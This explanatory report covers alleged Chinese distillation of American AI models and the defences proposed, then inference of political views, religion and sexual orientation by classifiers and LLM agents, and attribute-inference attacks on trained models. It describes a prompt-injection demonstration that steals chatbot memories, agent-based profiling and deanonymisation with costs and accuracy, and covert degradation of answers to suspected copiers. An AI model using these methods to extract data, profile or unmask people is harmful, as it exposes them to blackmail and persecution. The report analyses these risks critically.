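| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
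| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding, tool use |

Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a keen programmer might easily reach. The accounts stood out only when Anthropic looked at them together and saw shared payment methods, coordinated timing and tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts. It traced some of the traffic to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched other details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

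The most informative evidence about motive comes from MiniMax's campaign. Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing fitted MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An ordinary Claude user might also switch to a better model, but probably not at that scale while training a competitor.

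False accounts alone are much weaker evidence, because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and anyone there who wants it for any purpose has to go through a reseller. One of these resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

In April the White House took up the complaint in a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns. In June Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026).

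On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work on AI.

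### Dates that don't fit

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two of its own, V3 and R1. But according to Fortune (2025), V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve American models came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so DeepSeek could hardly have distilled them by mid-2025.

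The most likely explanation is that the agencies meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) mentions claims by some developers that the update drew on Gemini. DeepSeek also kept releasing new versions of V3 until the end of that year. If "R1 and V3" covers all of these, the list makes sense, but the campaign must have lasted longer than the agencies say. The agencies don't offer this explanation in their account of DeepSeek, and they describe R1 as released in early 2025. They don't appear to have published a correction.

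The error matters because the original R1 is the model that made DeepSeek famous. DeepSeek could have trained it on outputs from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are on the list and came out early enough. But most of the models on the list are too recent to be evidence of how DeepSeek built it, and the list omits o1, which OpenAI's researchers had suspected rivals of copying.

A smaller oddity is that the entry for Moonshot lists GPT-oss-20b among the distilled models. OpenAI gives that model away under a licence that lets almost anyone use it, so Moonshot would not have needed to get around any restrictions to train on its answers.

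The campaigns may still have happened despite these mistakes. Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar behaviour, and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish. But Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation, so the advisory isn't fully independent confirmation.

### What the accused say

China's embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", as PC Gamer reports. DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter.

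In 2025, when the journal *Nature* reviewed its paper on R1, DeepSeek had given a more specific answer than the embassy did. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They admitted that the model it was built on had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other companies' AI. DeepSeek had an interest in denying the copying, and its answer doesn't cover what it did afterwards.

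### How much does copying contribute?

Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and get some benefit from it, but that this is unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that they have kept up. She points to their own talented engineers and to other ways of acquiring secrets, such as hacking and hiring. Her view is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim about a "critical core". The agencies base that claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale shows only how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved.

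CNAS is more alarmed. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 150–400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model imitates good answers. CNAS concludes that even a third of the copied tokens would exceed that number "by orders of magnitude".

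A third would be 50–133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as much. An equal split is also misleading, because DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it collected roughly 1.4–3.8 billion tokens, less than it used for that stage of R1. However, Anthropic may have missed some of the traffic, and DeepSeek may have copied other companies' models more heavily.

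CNAS also argues that such capable companies would be making a remarkable mistake by putting so much into distillation if it weren't worthwhile. That argument would be more convincing if distillation were expensive. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its mid-range Sonnet models. At that price, all the exchanges together would have cost about $2–6 million, and DeepSeek's share less than $60,000. The true figures depend on which models the companies used and what their resellers charged, but a company might well spend such sums for a modest improvement.

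These prices also bear on the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. The figure was incomplete, but DeepSeek had said in its V3 report that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. Adding what DeepSeek paid for Claude's answers would probably have changed the figure very little. American companies paid the larger cost of building a model that could give those answers.

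To test properly how much copying helps, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and compare the results. CNAS admits that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming than on abstract puzzles, but that could be because they copied programming answers or because their developers concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

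### Attack, breach of contract or competition?

Google calls unauthorised distillation a form of intellectual property theft, but its investigators say the practice doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk, because it doesn't affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the service. The victim is the company that built the model, which mainly loses an advantage over its competitors.

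Toner describes the breach more narrowly, as a violation of contract. The big American companies' terms forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Copyright may not help the companies much, since US law generally doesn't protect text that has no human author.

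Some American companies worry that a crackdown would go too far. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with misappropriation. These companies also have interests of their own, since Nvidia sells chips to people who train models, and Meta said in August that it had used distillation in training its Muse Glimmer model.

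Companies that accuse rivals of copying can also be accused of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing without asking. An author might reasonably ask why training on a chatbot's answers is theft if training on her novel isn't. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

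This is a good argument against treating the AI companies as defenders of intellectual property in general, but a weaker defence of the copiers. The judge in the authors' case ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but objected to the pirated copies. By the same reasoning, someone could accept distillation and still object to 24,000 false accounts.

American companies have also copied one another. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI used OpenAI's output to train its models. CNAS wouldn't count this as "adversarial distillation", because its definition covers only models made for a foreign adversary or a company under an adversary's jurisdiction. That may be sensible for national security policy, but it means two companies can do much the same thing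 for the same reason and only one counts as an adversary.

### The companies' motive and the state's interest

The agencies say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns. That doesn't mean it ordered them, though it can benefit from a better model whoever decided to build it. In a press release quoted in PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026), the NSA argues that better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its capacity for cyberattacks. CNAS reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked on a system powered by DeepSeek, but none of this evidence shows that DeepSeek copied Claude for the military.

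The available evidence mostly points to a commercial motive. The companies targeted coding and tool use, which customers pay for, and they compete fiercely with one another. Google saw frequent copying by private companies in 2025 but no direct attacks on its leading models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. CNAS suggests that the campaigns' similar methods may indicate coordination, but rivals who used the same resellers would also appear to use similar methods.

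Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. This reflects the state's wishes, but it may still have been a business decision, because any company that wants to sell a chatbot in China has to satisfy the censors.

This distinction affects which defences an American AI company should choose. A company that copies to save money should stop once copying costs more than it saves, but a government that wanted the capability for its army might keep paying or try to steal the weights.

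### Making the answers less useful

Banning copiers' accounts doesn't work very well, because the resellers replace the banned accounts. Copiers also learn from a ban that the provider has noticed them. The agencies therefore recommend that the provider subtly alter the answers it gives suspected copiers, so that the copied data is worth less.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several ways a provider can make its answers less useful for training a copy. The provider can shorten the reasoning, reach the correct answer by a different route each time, make the style inconsistent, or quietly send a suspected copier's questions to a weaker model. Google says it already has defences that can make a student model perform worse.

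To see why this might work, suppose a copier pays 2 cents for each answer and the provider spoils one in ten. If the copier can't tell which answers are spoiled, it has to check them all. If checking costs 5 cents an answer, 100 answers cost $7 in total and only 90 are usable, so each usable answer costs about 7.8 cents, nearly four times the original 2 cents.

The defence is weaker when checking is easy. A copier can automatically run a repaired program to see whether it works, and coding is one of the abilities copiers want most. Reasoning is harder to check, because a correct answer can follow from muddled steps. The agencies say the Chinese companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

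This defence also harms honest users when the provider mistakes them for copiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that every prompting method it describes has harmless uses too. A teacher may want a model to show its reasoning, and a researcher testing it for errors may send thousands of nearly identical questions.

Even a fairly accurate detector could affect more honest users than copiers. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 that belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of the copiers but wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 21,600 copiers and 100,000 honest accounts, so 82% of the accounts getting altered answers would be honest. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest accounts, that share would fall to about a third.

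The harm to users flagged by mistake depends on how the provider alters the model's responses. An inconsistent style is a nuisance, but a researcher who unknowingly gets a weaker model may publish false results about the stronger one. Because the provider keeps the change secret to stop copiers from adapting, the researcher doesn't know to complain. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that won't make Claude worse for legitimate customers, but it didn't disclose in its February announcement how often its detectors flag the wrong people.

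## Who wants to infer political views, religion or sexual orientation, and how well can it be done?

Someone who works out another person's politics, religion or sexual orientation can get that person sacked, blackmailed or imprisoned, whereas copying a rival's model mostly harms the rival. There are documented cases of people seeking this information for most of the reasons one would expect, but there is less evidence that they use machine learning, because looking people up or tricking them is often easier. Models can now guess an American's party fairly well from that person's online writing, but the evidence for religion and sexual orientation is older and more limited.

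### Who wants to know, and why

Political parties want to infer people's views so they can decide whom to try to persuade. From 2017 Austria's postal service, which also sells marketing data, used an algorithm to estimate people's party leanings from social and demographic information. One man was so offended by the party the algorithm assigned him that he sued, and his case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

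Blackmailers look for people who have something to hide. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, warned of scammers on gay dating apps who threatened to out people unless they paid. The scammers didn't need to infer anyone's sexual orientation, because they had met their victims on the apps.

Employers may discriminate once they know an applicant's political views, religion or sexual orientation. Alessandro Acquisti and Christina Fong sent job applications to more than 4,000 US employers and set up social media profiles that showed the applicant as Muslim or Christian, or as gay or straight. Employers in Republican areas favoured the Christian applicant over the Muslim one, but the gay and straight applicants did about equally well. This is evidence that some employers use what they find online, but it doesn't show that they set out to learn an applicant's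 religion.

Outing people can be a form of harassment. In 2021 a Catholic newsletter, The Pillar, used commercially available phone data to link a senior American priest to a gay dating app, and he resigned. The Washington Post later reported that a Catholic group in Denver had spent millions of dollars on similar data and passed information about priests to their bishops. The group said it wanted to help the Church, so harassment is an outsider's description of its motive.

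States persecute people for all three traits. Human Rights Watch has documented security forces in Egypt, Iraq and Jordan using Grindr and Facebook to entrap gay and transgender people.

Only the Austrian and American cases involved inferring a trait from data collected for another purpose. Researchers often name other likely attackers, such as stalkers who use a language model to find a victim's anonymous account, but these examples are mostly hypothetical.

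### Why the law singles these traits out

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of data that reveals political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concerns sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The ban also covers data on health, ethnic origin and a few other traits. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason is that using such data can seriously threaten people's fundamental rights. In the Netherlands, for example, population registers that recorded religion helped the Nazi occupiers find Jews.

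Inferred traits can also count as sensitive data. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. It held that the partner's name was sensitive data because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the court added that the ban on processing such data applies regardless of whether the information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

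These rulings don't settle how uncertain a guess can be and still count as sensitive data. If guesses with only a 5% chance of being right counted, almost any fact about a person would be sensitive. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activity, so it may not apply to a curious relative, and blackmailers are unlikely to obey it.

### Learning from people who disclose

*Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) describes how an attacker can infer political views or sexual orientation that people keep private. The attacker collects public data, such as page likes, from people who disclose the trait, trains a classifier to predict the trait from that data, and runs the classifier on people who don't disclose it. The attacker could be an advertiser, a data broker or the social network itself.

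The best-known test of this method used Facebook Likes, which were public by default at the time. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used a personality-test app. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They then compressed the columns into 100 broad patterns of taste, or 30 for sexual orientation, and trained logistic regressions on them, as in the spam filter example. They tested each model on people it hadn't been trained on.

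| Distinction | Score (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Gay or straight, men | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Gay or straight, women | 75% |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 88% is the chance that the model gives the gay man the higher score when one gay man and one straight man are picked at random, not the share of men it labelled correctly. A model that scored people at random would get 50%.

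Suppose a model gives two gay men scores of 0.30 and 0.10, and three straight men scores of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The gay man has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one gay and one straight man, so the AUC is 83%. But if the model labels a man as gay only when his score is above 0.5, it will miss both gay men. Conversely, calling every man in the Facebook study straight would have been right for 95.7% of them, because only 4.3% had said on their profiles that they were interested solely in men.

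Avoiding obvious clues gives little protection. In Kosinski and colleagues' study, fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mostly on popular Likes that were weaker clues, such as Britney Spears. However, the study could test the model only on people who had disclosed their orientation. The model may do worse on men who hide theirs, because they may also be careful about what they like.

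*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a 2018 systematic review, lists only seven studies that inferred sexual orientation. Researchers have studied political views more. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), an algorithm compared photographs of liberals and conservatives on a US dating website and achieved an AUC of 72%. People score about 55% in similar tasks.

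People can also fool these classifiers, much as spammers fool filters. Jia and Gong describe a defence that adds misleading data to a person's public record. In one test against several attacks that guessed which city people lived in from their app ratings, changing an average of at most four ratings per person cut the attacks' accuracy by 75%. But the defence might not work against a language model that reads people's posts.

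### What Cambridge Analytica did

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, used a method much like the one in the Facebook study. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher working with the company, paid Americans to take a personality test through a Facebook app. According to the FTC, 250,000 to 270,000 people in the US used the app, and it collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million people worldwide. Kogan trained a model to predict personality from Likes, and his company matched the model's scores with American voter records.

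Cambridge Analytica's data on the friends of an app's users came through permissions that Facebook gave to apps, and most of those friends had never heard of the app. Academic papers sometimes describe this loosely. Jia and Gong, for example, write that Cambridge Analytica used people's public page likes.

It's also unclear whether the profiles changed any votes. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, say in passing that Cambridge Analytica's targeted advertising affected the US presidential election, but present no evidence of their own. The company worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign but denied using Kogan's data for it. Britain's data-protection regulator finished its investigation in 2020 and reported that the company had mostly used common methods, and that some of the company's own staff had doubted their accuracy.

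Research on persuasion also gives some reason for doubt. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in US general elections, and their best estimate of its effect on whom people voted for was zero. Kosinski and others, however, reported in 2017 that Facebook adverts for make-up got up to 50% more purchases when they were matched to people's personalities. But buying make-up is a much smaller decision than changing parties, and critics pointed out that Facebook's own software had affected who saw which advert.

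Cambridge Analytica paid for the data because it expected to sell the results to campaigns, so the case is good evidence of motive even if the profiles were useless.

### What language models can work out

An attacker no longer needs to train a classifier. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to guess facts about the writers. The best, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time. It could use small clues, such as a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, which probably means the writer lives in Melbourne.

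This result is now mainly of historical interest, and it doesn't cover political views, religion or sexual orientation. The eight attributes were age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The researchers produced the reference answers by reading the profiles themselves, and kept only those they were fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader, who could also have been wrong.

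More recent systems collect the posts as well as reading them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of four AI agents that plan the work, fetch someone's posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. The system found an average of 86 attributes for each of 250 active Reddit users, and the researchers classed 56% of these as sensitive. In a separate test on Twitter, building a profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a person would need about an hour.

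"Sensitive" is a broad category here that includes family problems and relationships. The researchers did not know the facts about the Reddit users, so they could only check whether the posts seemed to justify the inferences.

The evidence is better for political views. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether people were Democrats or Republicans. Their sample was 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose party the researchers inferred from the users' popularity in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The model judged each text separately and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Counting only the judgements with the highest confidence was usually the most accurate way to combine them.

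The researchers reported F1 scores. An F1 score reflects both the share of people assigned to a party who belong to it and the share of the party's members that the model finds. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Texts | Debating site | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed under politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |
| Filed under other subjects | 0.685 | 0.799 |

The "other subjects" included religion and economics, where people often talk about abortion or tax. But the model still did well when the researchers removed texts that seemed political. Mentions of Tesla and Taylor Swift tended to make the model more confident.

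Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to the general population, because everyone in the sample had revealed their party or was active in a partisan forum. The two parties were also about equally represented. Anyone who dislikes both parties, or never thinks about them, would inevitably be mislabeled.

Even people who post nothing see adverts, which platforms choose partly by predicting what each person will respond to. In 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by political belief, religious practice or sexual orientation. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested whether the adverts still gave clues. They had a language model analyse the Facebook adverts shown to 891 Australians. A malicious browser extension could collect such adverts.

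The model picked the right one of five party categories for 41.6% of people, compared with 20% for random guessing, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The volunteers were clearly unlike Australians in general, since always guessing the most common category nationally would have been right for only 3% of them. The model's F1 score was only 0.26, which suggests it did well on the larger groups and badly on the smaller ones.

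None of these newer results includes an accuracy figure for religion or sexual orientation. A language model could probably guess both from similar clues, but it would be a mistake to apply the party figures to them.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Inferring that an anonymous Reddit user is gay does little harm until someone identifies him. Du and colleagues found that people who revealed the most sensitive details tended to reveal fewer identifying ones, which suggests that many rely on anonymity for protection.

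In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, but the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. Each attempt cost $1–4, or about $1.50–6 per correct name.

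The researchers point out that these people were easier to find than most because they hadn't been trying to hide. They also built a system that matches profiles from two large collections and can leave a profile unmatched when confidence is low. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system matched 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles. In a harder test, linking the same person's comments in different Reddit film communities, it matched only 2.8%.

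A more realistic test used interviews about AI that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent apparently identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so the true number is uncertain. Scientists are also unusually easy to trace, since they publish their work under their own names.

### Stored chats and assistant memory

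Many people tell chatbots things they wouldn't post even anonymously. In July 2025 Fast Company reported that Google's search results included about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, some of them about users' sex lives or mental health. The users had chosen to share the chats and ticked a box that let search engines find them, but many probably didn't understand what the box did. OpenAI removed the option. A month later Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

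No attacker caused either leak, but some companies collect chats deliberately. In December 2025 the security company Koi found that a free VPN and related browser extensions, with about 8 million users in total, were recording conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. According to its privacy policy, the VPN shared browsing data with an affiliated company for marketing analysis. The motive was evidently money, but anyone who bought such chats could use a language model to search them for a particular trait.

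Some assistants also have a memory that stores facts about a user between conversations, which could save an attacker from reading years of chats. In November 2025 the security company Tenable described ways to steal ChatGPT users' memories and chat history by hiding instructions in web pages that the chatbot might read. Tenable was demonstrating a weakness and didn't report that any criminal had used it to learn someone's religion or sexual orientation.

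### Why most of the people flagged may not have the trait

When a trait is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 people have a trait, and the classifier is right 90% of the time both for people who have it and for people who don't. It would correctly flag 45 people and wrongly flag 95.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
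| Have the trait | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Don't have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The classifier flags 140 people, but only 45 of them have the trait, or 32%. In general, if *p* is the share of people who have the trait, *s* the share of those people that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then the share of flagged people who have the trait is:

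*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If half the people had the trait, the same classifier would be correct for 90% of the people it flagged. This is one reason it is easier to guess an American's party than to find members of a small minority.

The Facebook study's 88% for gay men implies an even lower share of correct flags than the 90% in this example does, though the two figures look similar. Suppose the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold low enough to flag 80% of the gay men would also flag about 21% of the straight men. If 4.3% of men are gay, as in the study's labels, only about 15% of those flagged would be gay.

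Whether this matters to an attacker depends on the motive. An advertiser who shows adverts to the 140 people reaches the intended group more than six times as often as one who chooses people at random, and each mistake costs almost nothing. A blackmailer who threatens the wrong person gains nothing and risks being reported to the police. He can set a stricter threshold because he needs only a few victims. If that threshold catches 30% of the group and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, he gets 15 people with the trait and about five without it.

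A persecutor may not care about mistakes, because the people wrongly accused are the ones who suffer. Officials may get into trouble for missing a dissident but often won't for detaining an innocent person. In Xinjiang, where China has detained huge numbers of Muslims, the police use a system that combines personal data from many sources and flags people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch found that the grounds included using too much electricity and giving enthusiastically to mosques. According to a leaked official document, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called "education and training" and detained another 706 as criminals.

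People may also trust a guess because a computer made it. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested whether models could infer the political views of people whose social media accounts were suspended. The models answered anyway, and were about as accurate as they were for active accounts, so they may have been guessing from usernames or pictures for the active accounts too. One OpenAI model was less accurate for conservatives and another for liberals, but someone who asked about a single person would see only a plausible answer.

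Kosinski and colleagues warned in 2013 that even an incorrect prediction could threaten someone's freedom or life. The councillor in the hospital example could lose his party's support over a rumour that he is gay even if it is false, and he would have no obvious way to disprove it.

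## What can a trained model reveal about sensitive traits of the people in its data?

Hospitals, banks and insurers train models on confidential records and then let outsiders query the models. An attacker who learns nothing useful from someone's public posts may therefore query a model trained on that person's record. Researchers have shown that querying the model can improve a guess about a trait the attacker doesn't know, but in most reported successes the attacker could have guessed about as well from general statistics.

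### Trying every possible answer

Suppose a hospital trains a model to recommend doses of a drug, and one of its inputs is which variant of a gene the patient has. An attacker knows a patient's age, height and weight, and the dose that suited him. She submits his details with each variant of the gene and compares the recommended doses with the one that suited him. She also considers how common each variant is, because a rare one needs stronger evidence.

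Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, express this as choosing the value t that maximises:

Pr(t) × f(y − A(v, t))

Here Pr(t) is how common the variant is, v is what the attacker knows, A(v, t) is the dose the model recommends, and y is the real dose. The function f gives the likelihood of an error as large as the gap between those two doses, which she can estimate from the accuracy figures that researchers often publish with a model.

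To take some invented numbers, suppose the real dose is 25 mg a week and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg.

| Variant | Frequency | Recommended dose | Error | Fit | Frequency × fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 36% | 40 mg | −15 mg | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| A/G | 34% | 32 mg | −7 mg | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| A/A | 30% | 22 mg | +3 mg | 0.93 | 0.28 |

The fit column shows how likely each error is compared with no error. A/A has the highest product, so the attacker guesses A/A even though it is the least common variant. The three products add up to 0.57, so her guess has only about a 49% chance of being right.

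### The warfarin study

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tried this on a model for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another, and a wrong dose can lead to a stroke or severe bleeding. Two genes account for some of the variation in the right dose. Researchers have published many dosing models that use these genes, often while keeping the patients' data private.

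The model in the study was trained on the records of 2,644 patients. For the gene VKORC1, always guessing the most common variant was right 36% of the time, and the attack was right up to 58% of the time. A model trained on the patients' data specifically to predict VKORC1 was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For the other gene, CYP2C9, guessing the most common variant was right 75% of the time, and the attack did no better.

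The researchers also ran the attack on 853 patients whose records they had kept out of the training data. For VKORC1, the attack was about three points less accurate on these patients. Most of the 22-point gain therefore did not depend on whether a patient's record was in the training data. The model had learned how the gene affects the dose, and that relationship holds for people who take warfarin in general.

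### Measuring the risk of being in the data

Yeom and colleagues wanted to isolate the risk to people whose records were used in training. They define attribute advantage as:

Pr(correct guess | person from the training data) − Pr(correct guess | person from the general population)

By this measure, the attack on VKORC1 had an advantage of about three points. The advantage depends partly on overfitting, when a model is more accurate on its training data than on new data, and partly on how much the trait affects the model's output.

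Suppose a gene has two equally common variants, and switching between them changes the recommended dose by 10 mg. If the standard deviation of the model's errors is 5 mg for patients in the training data and 10 mg for everyone else, the attacker guesses the variant correctly for about 84% of patients in the training data and 69% of other patients. The attribute advantage is the difference, 15 points.

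She would be right half the time for both groups if the gene made no difference to the dose, and almost every time for both if it changed the dose by 100 mg. The attribute advantage would be about zero in either case, even though the second would expose nearly everyone's gene. A low attribute advantage therefore means only that joining the data adds little risk, but the trait may still be easy to guess.

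Yeom and colleagues also consider comparing the attack with the best guess an attacker could make without the model. They don't use this measure in their analysis because it would count general patterns the model has learned as leaks about the people in its data.

### When membership gives away the trait

An attacker can sometimes infer a sensitive trait just from knowing that a person was in the training data. If a gay dating service trained a model on its users' profiles, showing that a man's profile was among them would suggest that he is gay or bisexual.

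Regulators have treated membership of such a service as sensitive. In 2021 Norway's data-protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. It reasoned that using Grindr was in itself information about a person's sexual orientation.

Membership inference would be an awkward way to find out whether a man is gay from a model trained on a gay dating service's profiles. The attacker needs his profile, or something close to it, to test whether the model's error on it is unusually low. She might have a photograph that he uses elsewhere, but a positive result could come from a scammer's fake profile with the same photograph. A negative result would also be weak evidence, since many gay men don't use the service.

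The snoop in the hospital example has a similar problem. Confirming that the councillor's message to the sexual health clinic was in the chatbot's training data would not establish the councillor's sexual orientation, because straight people go to sexual health clinics too.

Membership inference can also affect a model's legal status. Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, cite an argument by Michael Veale and colleagues that a model might count as personal data under the GDPR if such attacks can identify people. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a similar view, saying that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

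### Could the attacker have guessed without the model?

Imputation means filling in a missing trait from general patterns, and statisticians have used it since the 1970s to fill gaps in survey data. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), Jayaraman and Evans argue that many reported attacks do little more than impute.

Suppose 70% of 1,000 patients don't have a certain trait. Guessing that no patient has it is right for 700 of them. Predicting the trait from age, town and job, using public statistics, is right for 780, and an attack that also queries the model is right for 790. A paper that compared the attack only with the simplest guess would report a gain of nine percentage points, even though eight of them came from the public statistics and only one from the model.

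Jayaraman and Evans made this comparison with real data. They trained one neural network on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $90,000 a year, and another on Texas hospital records to predict which operation patients had. They then tried several attacks that used only the models' outputs. The table shows the most accurate attack, which combined those outputs with imputation.

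| Trait | Most common value | Imputation | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (census) | 52% | 59% | 64% |
| Race (census) | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Gender (hospital) | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| Ethnicity (hospital) | 72% | 72% | 74% |

The model added one or two points in three of the four cases. The five-point gain for gender in the census data is harder to dismiss. Attacks that did not use the traits' frequencies often did worse than always guessing the most common value, and two of them got people's race right only 6% of the time.

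An attack that guesses nobody has a rare trait can be highly accurate on average without exposing anyone who has it. Jayaraman and Evans therefore also tested whether an attacker could pick out a small group of people who probably had the trait.

### When access to the model did help

In this test, the attacker had to choose the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 whose records were in the hospital training data. About 28% of the 10,000 were Hispanic, so choosing at random would be right about 28% of the time.

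The researchers varied how much the attacker already knew by giving her between 50 and 5,000 other complete patient records. They also tried a white-box attack, in which the attacker found the ten units in the network whose activity was most closely associated with being Hispanic, then ranked patients by those units' activity. Both attacks also used imputation. The table shows how many of the 100 chosen patients were Hispanic on average.

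| Records the attacker had | Imputation alone | Using the model's outputs | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model. An attacker with only 50 records did about twice as well with white-box access as with imputation alone, because the model had learned patterns from 50,000 patients that she couldn't work out from so few records. The model's outputs were much less useful than white-box access, and without imputation they were no better than choosing at random.

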